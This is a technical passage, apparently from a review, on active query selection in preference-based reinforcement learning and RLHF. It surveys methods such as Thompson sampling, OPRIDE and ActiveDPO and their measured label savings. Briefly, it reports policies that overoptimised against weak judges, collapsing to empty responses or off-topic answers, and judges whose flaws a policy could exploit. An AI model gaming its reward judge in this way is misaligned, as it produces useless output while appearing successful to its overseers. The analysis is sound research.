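The first term is an ordinary reward that adds up step by step, so reinforcement learning can maximise it. The bonus doesn't, because the value of visiting one place depends on where else the policy goes. Maximising the bonus means maximising a convex function over visitation distributions, which is NP-hard in general. Earlier research found the problem intractable even for a finite environment with known dynamics.

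### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with a random draw:

1. Draw one reward function at random from those that fit the labels, in proportion to their probability.
2. Find the behaviour that is best under the drawn function.
3. Show it to the judge alongside a comparison behaviour.

The second step is ordinary reinforcement learning, so the method avoids the difficult optimisation. It also selects each behaviour with a probability equal to that behaviour's chance of being the best, so it picks A in 56% of draws, B in 42% and C in 2%.

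Schlaginhaufen and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for comparisons, Randomized Preference Optimization. In each round, the algorithm draws reward weights from a normal distribution centred on the current estimate, trains a policy on them, and pairs one of that policy's attempts with one from the previous round's policy for comparison. A second variant centres the draws on zero. Its policies may behave badly throughout training, because it doesn't use the labels to judge which behaviour is good until it computes the final policy.

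The two variants have different goals. Cumulative regret is the total reward lost during learning compared with always using the best policy, and the first variant limits it. Simple regret is the shortfall of the final policy alone, and the second variant limits that. If a robot practises in simulation, bad attempts during training cost little and simple regret is the better measure. For both variants, the shortfall per round, or of the final policy, shrinks with the number of rounds T in proportion to

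√(κd³/T),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features and κ is the largest possible value of 1/[p(1 − p)]. If no two attempts can differ in reward by more than 4, κ is 57, but if they can differ by 10, it is about 22,000. Optimistic methods have a better dependence on d, with d² in place of d³, which is the price of random draws in this analysis.

With five features, κ = 57 and an acceptable shortfall of 0.1, the formula gives about 700,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The experiment used at most 150 labels from a program to train agents to balance a pole on a simulated cart. Over ten runs, these agents performed about as well as an agent trained with 4.9 million readings of the true reward.

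Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also tested a version that asks for labels in batches. It collects unlabelled pairs of attempts until labelling them all would increase the determinant of V by a set factor (2 in the experiment). It then picks pairs to label by the D-optimal criterion, stopping once the determinant reaches the value it would have had if every pair had been labelled. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of T, so many people can answer at the same time, and the regret bound gets worse by only a constant factor.

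On the cart, this version needed significantly fewer labels than the others and reached the highest performance. One of the others used the same batches without D-optimal selection, so the comparison isolates the value of choosing pairs within a batch. Every version used random draws, so the comparison can't show whether they helped, and greedy sampling might have balanced the pole just as well.

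The proofs also use a wider distribution for drawing the weights, for much the same reason that proofs for optimistic methods need a large k. Doubling all four standard deviations in the example would make C the best behaviour in about 14% of draws instead of 2%.

### Drawing both sides of the comparison

A comparison needs two behaviours, and a second draw can supply the other one. The idea comes from dueling bandits, a simpler problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options from a fixed list and sees only which one wins. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, proposed a method that works from the win counts of each pair:

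1. Discard options that are unlikely to be the overall winner, judging by confidence bounds on their win rates.
2. Draw a plausible win probability for every pair, and take the remaining option that beats the most others in this draw.
3. Draw new win probabilities for that option's pairings, and choose the rival with the highest drawn chance of beating it.

The algorithm in *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (2021) draws the chance that one option beats another from a beta distribution with parameters wins + 1 and losses + 1. It sets an option's chance against itself to one half, so if every rival's draw is lower than that, it compares the option with itself. Showing the best option twice adds no regret, but it wastes a label. According to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), when one of K options beats every other, the regret after T comparisons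 is on the order of K log T + K² log log T, so the learner makes bad comparisons less and less often.

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended posterior sampling, another name for Thompson sampling, from fixed options to whole trajectories. The agent has to learn both how the environment works and what the judge prefers, so it samples a guess about each.

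Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, aim the two draws at finding the best final policy. Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), can start from a set of existing comparisons. Each round then has four steps:

1. Draw two complete hypotheses, each with its own reward function and its own dynamics.
2. Compute the best policy under each hypothesis.
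3. Run each policy once and ask the judge which attempt was better.
4. Update the probabilities of all the hypotheses.

After the last round, the algorithm outputs the best policy under the single most probable hypothesis.

In the four-behaviour example, two independent draws compare A with B 47% of the time and involve C only 4% of the time. In the other 49%, both draws select the same behaviour. Redrawing until they differ would raise the share of A–B comparisons to 93%. Top-two methods for bandits redraw in this way, and *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes them as statistically optimal for that problem. It also notes that algorithms designed to limit regret are known to be suboptimal for identifying the best policy. PSPL is inspired by the top-two approach but does not redraw. In a random environment, though, two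 attempts by the same policy can still differ and give the judge something to compare.

For an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per attempt, Agnihotri and colleagues prove that the final policy's shortfall after K rounds is of the order of

√(S²AH³/K),

leaving out logarithms. With ten states, two actions, ten steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, the formula gives 200,000 comparisons for a shortfall of 1 out of a possible 10.

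The full bound also contains a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of existing comparisons. With 100 comparisons from a nearly perfect judge, this factor is below one in ten billion, however many states there are. That is hard to believe for a large environment, where 100 comparisons could hardly reveal the best action in every state. The bound also has a more plausible qualitative implication, that more existing labels, and labels from a more competent judge, leave less to learn from new queries.

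Exact probabilities are impractical to compute, so the practical version of PSPL approximates each draw by refitting. It keeps each new label with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6, adds noise to the starting assumptions, and finds the most probable hypothesis given the remaining labels. Two refits give different hypotheses, much as the networks in an ensemble differ because they are trained on different random resamples.

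In simulations on two small control tasks, RiverSwim and MountainCar, this version had lower regret than Dueling Posterior Sampling and an optimistic method. PSPL started with 1,000 existing comparisons and Dueling Posterior Sampling also started with some, but the optimistic method had none, so only the result against Dueling Posterior Sampling is reasonably fair. PSPL also lets its user specify how careful and knowledgeable the judge is. When those settings were wrong, it performed worse but stayed ahead.

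PSPL also did better than Dueling Posterior Sampling in a test on image generation. However, each group of prompts had a budget of 100,000 rounds, and an automated score replaced the human judge. The test therefore provides little evidence of how PSPL would do with a few hundred human answers.

### Information-directed sampling

Thompson sampling explores only as a by-product of its random draws. Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced for bandits in 2014, calculates how much each choice would teach the learner. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, adapt it to comparisons:

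1. Use the labels to compute a probability distribution over possible environments, including their rewards.
2. For each policy, calculate its expected total reward and the information its attempts are expected to provide.
3. Run the policy with the highest value of expected reward + (λ/2) × information.

In the example, the first term is the average estimated reward of a pair, and the second is the expected information that one label gives about the four rewards.

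| Pair | Average estimated reward | Standard deviation of predicted preference | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| A and D | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| B and D | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| A and C | −0.50 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| B and C | −0.55 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| C and D | −1.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

C and D offer about four times as much information as A and B, but their average reward is 1.95 lower. The rule selects A and B unless one bit of information is worth more than about 16 units of reward. The weight λ therefore acts like k in the optimistic rule. A moderate value selects the useful query, while an extreme value turns the rule back into disagreement sampling.

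In this example, the expected-reward term is needed to distinguish the pair A and B from the pair C and D, because a label on either pair provides about 0.03 bits of information about which behaviour is best. An answer in favour of C would make C's small chance of being the best several times larger, which adds to the measured information even though A would remain the right choice.

Qi and colleagues let the user choose a learning target, which is what the information should be about. For large environments, they use a simplified version that leaves out unimportant detail. Their information term also includes the rewards at each step, which the agent never observes, so it can overstate how much the agent will learn from a label. With a finite number of states and actions, the total regret over T rounds is at most on the order of H²√(SAT), averaged over the environments the learner considers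 possible. For the environment with ten states, two actions and ten steps, reducing the average shortfall to 1 again takes about 200,000 rounds. An approximation that needs less computation has nearly the same guarantee and works with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

### Choosing from recorded behaviour

The rules so far assume that the agent can produce any behaviour the program selects to show. Sometimes the program must instead find the most useful pair in a fixed collection of recordings. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose those pairs by differences in estimated value.

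OPRIDE works as follows:

1. Train several reward models on the labels so far.
2. For each one, use the recordings to estimate a value function, which gives the total future reward available from each situation.
3. Find the two clips and the two value functions, V₁ and V₂, with the largest |(V₁(clip 1) − V₂(clip 1)) − (V₁(clip 2) − V₂(clip 2))|.
4. Ask the judge to compare those clips, and repeat.

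The score is high when one value function strongly favours the first clip and the other strongly favours the second. This resembles disagreement sampling, but using values instead of rewards removes some irrelevant uncertainty. Yang and colleagues give an example with four actions. Two lead to a dead end and have uncertain immediate rewards between −1 and 1. The other two lead to situations with high returns and have a known immediate reward of zero. A rule based on reward differences compares the first two actions, although the best policy uses neither. If the agent can avoid an action, the action's uncertain reward affects the value function only if the action might be worth choosing.

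This advantage disappears if each behaviour is a complete attempt with nothing after it, as in the four-behaviour example. OPRIDE's formula would then pick B and C, because the reward gap between them is the most uncertain. The version that Yang and colleagues analyse mathematically considers only policies that could still be optimal, but the practical algorithm omits this restriction. In the example, confidence intervals of one standard deviation would rule out C and D, leaving A and B. With intervals of two standard deviations, C would narrowly remain.

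The guarantee for the analysed version splits the final policy's shortfall into two parts. The first shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, and the second shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. More labels cannot make up for recordings that lack good behaviour.

In the experiments, a scripted judge compared 50-step clips from robot-arm recordings, and each method had only ten queries per task. The following test changed the selection rule but kept the same policy training. Scores are averages over five runs, and a score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

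| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement sampling | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 72 | 79 | 93 |
| Button press | 77 | 67 | 78 |
| Door close | 72 | 88 | 95 |
| Faucet close | 59 | 49 | 73 |
| Peg insertion | 14 | 10 | 79 |
| Reach | 83 | 87 | 88 |
| Sweep | 29 | 18 | 79 |
| Average | 58 | 57 | 83 |

Disagreement sampling did no better than random pairs on average, while OPRIDE did much better than both. Most of its lead came from peg insertion and sweeping, but OPRIDE also had the highest average on every other task. This is some of the clearest evidence that aiming queries at good behaviour can save labels, because the methods differ only in their selection rule.

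An older method, Information Directed Reward Learning, also chooses queries whose labels help to identify the best policy. On a partly different set of ten robot-arm tasks, it averaged 57 with ten queries, compared with 65 for OPRIDE and 30 for a method that uses disagreement sampling. The two methods that aim at the best policy scored much closer to each other than to the third, which suggests that having this aim matters more than the exact formula. Their scores were closer still in simulated mazes, at 53 and 57.

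The labels contribute little to some of these scores. When Yang and colleagues gave every step a reward of zero, the same training algorithm scored 58 on pushing an object, compared with 59 using OPRIDE's ten labels. This can happen because training from recordings keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, some of which was already good. Sweeping is better evidence that the labels help, because the algorithm scored only 29 on it with a reward of zero.

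On a hammering task, OPRIDE's score rose from 50 with ten labels to 76 with 20, then levelled off, reaching 79 with 30 and 80 with 100. OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor where the value estimates disagree, so that doubtful rewards have less influence on the policy.

Yang and colleagues also recruited 15 people to make 50 comparisons each for each of five Atari games. OPRIDE scored highest on all five. On Breakout, it scored 257, compared with 154 for the older information-directed method and 126 for disagreement sampling. But OPRIDE chose the clips that people compared, and the description does not make clear whether the other methods also got labels for the queries they chose.

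### Showing the judge predicted failures

Greedy sampling, optimism and Thompson sampling all tend to skip behaviour that the reward model expects to be bad. One earlier system seeks it out. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, which synthesises clips that no agent has ever performed. It first learns a model of how the environment works from random behaviour or other recordings. Then it repeats the following steps:

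1. Synthesise four clips: one on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, one with the highest predicted reward, one with the lowest, and one as different as possible from everything labelled so far.
2. Ask a person to mark each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. Refit the reward models.

The four types are substitutes for the clip whose label would most improve the agent, which Reddy and colleagues could not compute. To keep the clips realistic, the program maximises

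usefulness + λ × log(probability of the clip),

where the learned model of the environment supplies the probability.

Asking about clips with a high predicted reward reveals behaviour that the reward model overrates. In a navigation task, the first examples showed an agent moving up and to the right towards a goal, so the model predicted even higher rewards beyond the goal. The clips with the highest predicted reward were therefore in the far corner, and the simulated user marked them as neutral. After a few more queries, the clips with the highest predicted reward clustered at the goal.

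Showing people predicted failures can give the reward model labelled examples of bad situations. An agent that is learning to earn reward avoids these situations, so its own behaviour supplies few examples, and the reward model may not score them as bad when the agent starts somewhere new. Predicted failures also let the user check whether the model correctly identifies what is dangerous. Some may be good behaviour that the model underrates and that greedy sampling would almost never show.

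Because the clips are synthetic, a person can label an accident without the robot having to cause one. This is an advantage over optimism, which may lead a real robot to try a dangerous action because that action's reward is uncertain. The random behaviour used to learn the environment model may still include accidents, though the same model can be reused for many later tasks.

ReQueST asks people for categories, so a single label can show that a step is unsafe, whereas a comparison between two failures shows only which is worse. Comparisons therefore usually work better when they pair a predicted failure with ordinary or good behaviour. In the four-behaviour example, this means comparing C with A instead of D. The judge would prefer A about 90% of the time, confirming that C ranks below the behaviour the robot intends to use.

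The navigation test strongly favoured ReQueST. Agents trained in one corner of a square and were then tested from the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. The main competitor, which used greedy sampling in the training environment, never reached the trap during training and so learned nothing about it. Its agents failed 75% of the time. But when Reddy and colleagues tested the methods from the original corner, ReQueST did no better than its competitors and sometimes did worse, because real behaviour from the training environment was then more relevant.

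A car-racing game gave stronger support, because ReQueST still did better when training and testing used the same starting conditions. The other methods produced repetitive clips in which the car rarely drove off the road. Removing each type of query in turn showed that the predicted failures mattered most in this game. In the navigation task, removing them made no difference, while removing the uncertain clips hurt performance. All these results come from three runs with simulated users.

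In the racing game, the program produced clips that were impossible to understand when it could alter every frame freely. Reddy and colleagues therefore had to start each clip from a real frame and allow only movements that were possible according to the environment model.

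## How many labels do these methods save on language models?

Measured label savings on language models range from more than tenfold to none, and much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared its method with. A language model can write as many examples as needed for people to compare, and each is a real example of its behaviour. This avoids a problem with synthesising clips of a racing car, which have to be kept physically possible.

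### Many candidates, one label

A chatbot's whole response counts as a single action and does not affect which prompt comes next, so a program can sample many responses to the same prompt. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Sampling them takes only computing time, and the judge reads only the two chosen for comparison.

Policy-aligned queries are therefore easy to produce. A robot's program has to search a buffer for recent attempts, while a chatbot's program can sample from the current model. But responses from one model often resemble each other. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asked whether a remark about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. Among 16 responses, the reward models' predictions of the judge's choice differed least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."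 and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral." How many labels these methods could save depends on how often random pairs are as alike as the first pair.

### Updating after every 64 labels

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned from example answers. They used each of 200,000 training prompts, on subjects such as writing, coding and science, for one query. The judge was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. For each query, they used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the judge's scores for the two responses into a probability, then drew the label at random with that probability. They compared four regimes.

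| Regime | Source of the responses | When the models change | Pair the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all the labels | Two random responses |
| Periodic | Model from the last round | Every 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
| Online | Current model | Every 64 labels | Two random responses out of 16 |
| Information-directed | Current model | Every 64 labels | The two out of 16 with the most disagreement |

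Each periodic round retrains both models from their starting points on all the labels so far, which was also the most reliable choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. But full retraining takes a lot of compute, so it can't happen often. The online regimes instead adjust the existing models slightly after every batch.

The information-directed regime measures disagreement among 100 small heads, which together add less than 5% to the number of parameters. One large network processes the prompt and response, and each head turns its output into a score. Each head includes a trained network and another whose random weights never change. The random parts differ between heads, so the scores tend to differ on responses unlike the labelled ones and to agree where labels have trained the heads. From 120 pairs, the program selects for labelling the one whose predicted preference has the largest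 variance across the heads.

This rule is disagreement sampling restricted to what the current policy generates. Despite the regime's name, it has no term for expected reward, unlike the information-directed sampling of Qi and colleagues. The restriction matters because disagreement sampling selected the pair C and D in the earlier four-behaviour example, but a policy that has learned to favour A and B will seldom generate C.

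The policy then learns from the reward model's predictions. When the program compares response y with response y′, training changes the log-probability of y in proportion to

p(y over y′) − 1/2 + ε.

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent parameters. Because that average also changes, the policy can gradually change much more than a penalty with a fixed reference policy would allow.

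Asghari and colleagues call the small positive number ε an affirmative nudge. Without it, online training improved the policy for a while, and then the policy collapsed. Suppose p is 0.7. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.2 for the better response and −0.2 for the worse one, so training pushes down as hard as it pushes up. If ε is 0.05, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15. One plausible explanation is that repeated downward pushes move probability onto text the model would not normally write, while the nudge keeps it on responses the model does produce. The researchers also tried returning to a policy from before the collapse and lowering the learning rate, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

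The measure of success was the win rate, the judge's average probability of preferring the trained model's response to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed regime matched the win rate that the offline regime reached with 200,000. At one minute per comparison, labelling would take a person about 330 hours instead of 3,300.

The paper's thousandfold figure is an extrapolation. For the offline and information-directed regimes, Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after n labels with

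w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are free, and then extended the curves. On these curves, a million information-directed labels are worth a billion offline ones. But there were only 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data.

Setting the two curves equal gives an equivalent number of offline labels that grows as a power of the number of information-directed labels. The paper's tenfold and thousandfold figures imply a power of about 2.2. The forecast is sensitive to this power, since with 1.8 the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold rather than a thousandfold. The formula also allows the win rate to approach 100%, which a model of fixed size may never do.

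### How much comes from choosing the pair

The tenfold saving comes from several changes at once. Moving from offline to online gives the judge fresh responses to compare, but it also changes how the policy trains. The offline policy learns from random pairs of its own responses, while the online policy learns mostly from the responses that the reward model ranks highest and lowest out of 16, and its training includes the nudge. These training changes need no extra labels, so someone with a fixed set of labels might be able to get some of the online gain.

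Comparing the online and information-directed regimes is a better test of selection. In the information-directed regime, the judge sees the most uncertain pair instead of a random one, and the reward model gains the small heads. This regime also uses a more flexible head for its main score, but this kind of head did not improve the other regimes. Asghari and colleagues describe the gains from both online learning and selection as enormous. However, the tenfold figure compares the complete method with the offline regime, so it is larger than the gain from selection alone.

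An earlier study from the same group, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen. It trained only the reward model and left the language model, the small Gemini Nano, unchanged. For each prompt, a program sampled 100 responses and chose two for the judge to compare. At test time, it sampled another 100 and returned the one the reward model scored highest. Double Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible reward function to choose each response, needed about a tenth as many labels to match the result of 30,000 random pairs.

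In the 2024 study, the rule that picks the pair with the largest variance did very well early on but later fell far behind Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept gathering information about responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor. The same rule worked well in the 2026 study, perhaps because the policy had improved and offered fewer poor candidates. None of that study's four regimes used Thompson sampling, so we do not know whether Thompson sampling would have done better. In the 2024 study, every method's win rate also appeared to level off as labels accumulated, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of their reward models. This is another reason to be cautious about a curve that climbs to 100%.

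### Random pairs from the current policy

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh and colleagues compared selection with a stronger baseline, which drew random pairs from the current policy. Both methods therefore benefited from fresh responses.

They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy under KL regularisation gives

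r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt.

The language model therefore has an implicit reward, and the constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. DPO trains the language model directly so that this implicit reward predicts the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula.

The active rule first kept the prompts on which the model's responses had the lowest average log-probability, then picked from these the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Oh and colleagues tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. They drew 10,000 examples for each task from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, through the stronger Skywork to OpenAI's GPT-5. Both methods received the same number of labels.

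The table gives results for five of the 27 combinations, averaged over three runs. The win rate is against the starting model, and the change in ability is the percentage-point change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Ability, random | Ability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
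| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 70% | 69% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Random pairs had a higher average win rate than actively selected pairs in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. Active selection also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle of asking and updating instead of 9. The extra computing may be worthwhile when an expert provides the labels, but only if it reduces the number of questions the expert has to answer.

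Some models were badly damaged despite high win rates. When Gemma-2B learned from Beaver, a reward model for safety, the average length of its sampled responses fell from 206 characters to zero within 500 steps, while its win rate rose above 70%. The empty responses were harmless but useless. A Llama model that learned from DeBERTa answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about a rigged election. This is overoptimisation against the judge itself, so more labels from the same judge would not have corrected it.

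Active selection seemed to prevent some of these collapses. On the harmlessness task, with Beaver or DeBERTa as the judge, Gemma-2B lost about 10 to 12 points of ability with random pairs and almost nothing with selected pairs. But on general instructions with the Skywork judge, it lost more than 9 points whether pairs were random or selected. The Llama model in the last row of the table collapsed only with selected pairs. With three runs per combination, one collapsed run can account for most of an average loss, so the evidence that active selection prevents collapse is weak.

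### Wide gaps and narrow gaps

The second stage of Oh and colleagues' active rule picks the pairs on which the model is most confident, although they describe the rule as uncertainty-based. In DPO, the size of the update from one label is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. This factor is 0.5 when the implicit reward gap is 0. When the gap is 4 and the judge agrees with the model, it is only 0.02, so the label changes almost nothing, and the rule helps only when the model is confident but wrong.

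In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier method that this rule is based on. It worked well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. They suggest that wide predicted gaps are useful early in training, when many of the predictions are wrong, but stop being useful once most are right.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, obtained a similar result with Llama-3-8B. They sampled eight responses per prompt and used a reward model as the judge. Training on the pairs with the smallest implicit gap produced better policies than training on random pairs, and training on the pairs with the largest gap produced worse ones. The smallest-gap rule kept improving the policy over several rounds, while random pairs brought little or no further gain. Collecting more of the labels in the early rounds also worked better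 than collecting more of them later.

ActiveDPO, the method of Lin and colleagues, looks for pairs that would teach the model something new. Let g be the difference between the gradients of the implicit reward for the two responses, which describes how the model's parameters affect the gap between them. Let V be the sum of ggᵀ over the pairs already selected. The rule picks the pair with the largest

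√(gᵀV⁻¹g).

This resembles D-optimal selection and updates in the same way after each choice, but it uses gradients instead of known features and does not discount for noise in the judge. A full gradient has one entry per model parameter, so Lin and colleagues compute it only for a small set of added weights and compress it to 8,192 numbers by random projection. They also scale every gradient to the same length, because otherwise the rule would favour short responses.

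With equal numbers of labels, ActiveDPO produced responses with higher average reward than random selection and two earlier methods on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length. In each round, 50 pairs were selected for labelling from 3,000 generated from 1,000 prompts. Reward models trained on human labels supplied both the labels and the final scores, and each evaluation used only 100 prompts. In one test the methods' scores were nearly equal by the last round, and Lin and colleagues note that differences tend to shrink on larger models. The results do not show how many fewer labels ActiveDPO would need to match the other methods' performance.

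Another of their experiments suggests that no fixed set of pairs is best for every model. They trained two versions of Gemma-2B on different example answers, then gave both the same three sets of labelled pairs. The set that led to the highest win rate for one version led to the lowest for the other.

### Pairs with a large difference in quality

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about wide gaps. For each prompt, they collected one response from each of 30 language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. A separate reward model with 20 small heads estimated each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. The program chose two of the 30 responses, and a large Qwen model labelled the pair. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model and, separately, a new reward model on the finished dataset.

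They proposed two selection rules. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws a plausible score for every response and picks the highest-scoring one, then draws new scores and picks the lowest. DeltaUCB adds the uncertainty to one response's score, subtracts it from the other's, and picks the pair in which the first response is then most likely to beat the second.

The next table compares these rules with four others on about 60,000 prompts. The two quality columns show the Qwen judge's average scores, out of 5, for the preferred and rejected responses. The remaining columns show improvements over the starting model in points out of 100. DPO, IPO and SimPO train a policy directly on labelled pairs. These policies were tested on four benchmarks, with separate benchmarking for the reward model.

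| Selection rule | Preferred | Rejected | DPO | IPO | SimPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | +4.6 | +12.3 | +16.6 | +27.8 |
| Largest uncertainty | 3.7 | 3.2 | +1.6 | −26.4 | +1.3 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 | 4.6 | +2.3 | +12.8 | +10.3 | +22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson | 4.8 | 2.0 | +12.7 | +15.8 | +18.1 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | +12.0 | +12.6 | +17.5 | +33.9 |
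| Small Qwen against large Qwen | 4.5 | 2.9 | +13.7 | +9.8 | +14.5 | +10.0 |

Under DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 labels on pairs chosen by the new rules outperformed 60,000 labels on random pairs, a reduction to a sixth of the labels or fewer. More than half of double reversed Thompson sampling's advantage over random pairs came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which simulates human preferences between responses. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 labels to match the full dataset without active selection.

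The advantage also depends on the training method. Double reversed Thompson sampling scores higher than random pairs by 8.1 points under DPO, 3.5 under IPO and 1.5 under SimPO. The SimPO gap is no larger than the usual variation between runs. Under IPO and SimPO, the new rules still reached their best results with fewer labels, while random pairs needed the large dataset to reach theirs.

The bottom row of the table complicates the claim about saving labels. The rule in that row always pairs a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and assumes the larger model's response is better. It uses no labels from the judge, yet it gave the best result under DPO. Part of the benefit of wide gaps therefore seems to come from showing the model a good response next to a bad one, rather than from learning what the judge prefers. However, the same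 data trained a poor reward model.

Wide gaps were useful here but useless to Oh and colleagues because the gaps measure different things. ActiveUltraFeedback predicts the gap with a separate reward model, and the policy that will learn from the pair has not yet trained on any such data. At the start of DPO, that policy equals the reference policy, so its implicit gap is zero for every pair and every label has a substantial effect. Oh and colleagues instead selected pairs that the policy had already learned to separate.

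The gain from double reversed Thompson sampling also depends on which models write the responses. It fell from 11.2 points to 1.7 when Melikidze and colleagues used only the 15 largest models, and was 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest. Sixteen responses from a single good policy may include none as bad as a tiny model's worst answer, so this saving may not carry over to a program that samples only from the current policy.

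### Why the results differ

| Study | Baseline | Judge | Policy training | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Fixed data from the starting model | Gemini 1.5 Pro reward model | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 9 billion | Over 10 times fewer labels |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Random pairs from a fixed model | Gemini Pro reward model | None, best of 100 responses | Gemini Nano | About 10 times fewer labels |
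| Oh and colleagues | Random pairs from the current policy | Reward models and GPT-5 | DPO | 1.7–7 billion | No consistent gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Random pairs from 30 models | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | DPO, IPO, SimPO | 8 billion | A sixth of the labels under DPO |
| Lin and colleagues | Random pairs from the current policy | Reward models | DPO | 2–7 billion | Higher reward for equal labels |

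The largest saving and the null result differ partly because the studies used different baselines. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold figure includes the benefit of labelling fresh responses, whereas both methods in Oh and colleagues' study had that benefit. For someone who already samples from the current policy, the relevant saving is over random pairs from that policy, and is probably well below tenfold.

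The training method probably matters as much. In DPO, each labelled pair provides information about the judge and also trains the policy, and these purposes can conflict. Double Thompson sampling in ActiveUltraFeedback paired responses scoring 4.9 and 4.6 out of 5. A label on such a pair helps identify the best response, but DPO then pushes the policy away from the lower-scoring one, even though it is excellent too.

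A separate reward model removes much of this conflict. In the information-directed regime, the judge sees the most uncertain pair, but the reward model ranks three-quarters of the pairs that train the policy far apart, and most of those come from prompts that received no label in that batch. The table from ActiveUltraFeedback fits this explanation. Pairs selected by uncertainty produced a reward model about as good as random pairs did, but much worse policies when they trained the policies directly. Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model, which did somewhat better than the offline regime but was not competitive with their online method.

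The choice of judge can reverse a comparison. In Oh and colleagues' harmlessness tests, active selection had a higher win rate than random selection in five of six combinations with Beaver or DeBERTa, but in none of the three with GPT-5-mini. With weak judges, some runs using random selection collapsed and lowered that method's average, so part of the apparent benefit of active selection there was protection from a bad judge.

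Model size explains less, since the largest trained policies in the table, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, belong to studies that found large savings. Oh and colleagues nonetheless suspect that modern models have already learned so much that any reasonable set of pairs will do, and Lin and colleagues' observation about larger models is consistent with this. All of these models are tiny compared with today's leading systems, so the trend at that scale is unknown.

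Asking fewer questions also saves labels. Asghari and colleagues requested one label for every prompt, even where the reward model could already predict the answer. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Haytham M., 2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to decide whether to ask. Where the reward models are reliable enough, they supply a synthetic label in place of the judge's. *AERO* reports competitive results with fewer queries than online DPO and strong active methods, on models of several families and sizes. But if the whole ensemble shares an error, the program would label its own mistake as correct and train on it.

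### Savings with human judges

None of these studies measured label savings with people answering the selected queries. In several, a reward model trained on human labels judged the comparisons instead. The judge in the 2024 Google DeepMind study correctly predicted about 75% of held-out human choices. The Qwen judge in ActiveUltraFeedback agreed with people on 62.7% of comparisons in a validation test.

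Simulated judges may make selection look better than it is. Such a judge applies one scoring function to every pair, without the fatigue that long responses cause in people. The same judge often scores the finished policy, so a policy that exploits the judge's flaws counts as a success. People also disagree about what makes a good answer, and they may disagree on the same pairs that reward models do. Zhou and Biyik found no advantage from selection on robot tasks with crowdsourced human labels.

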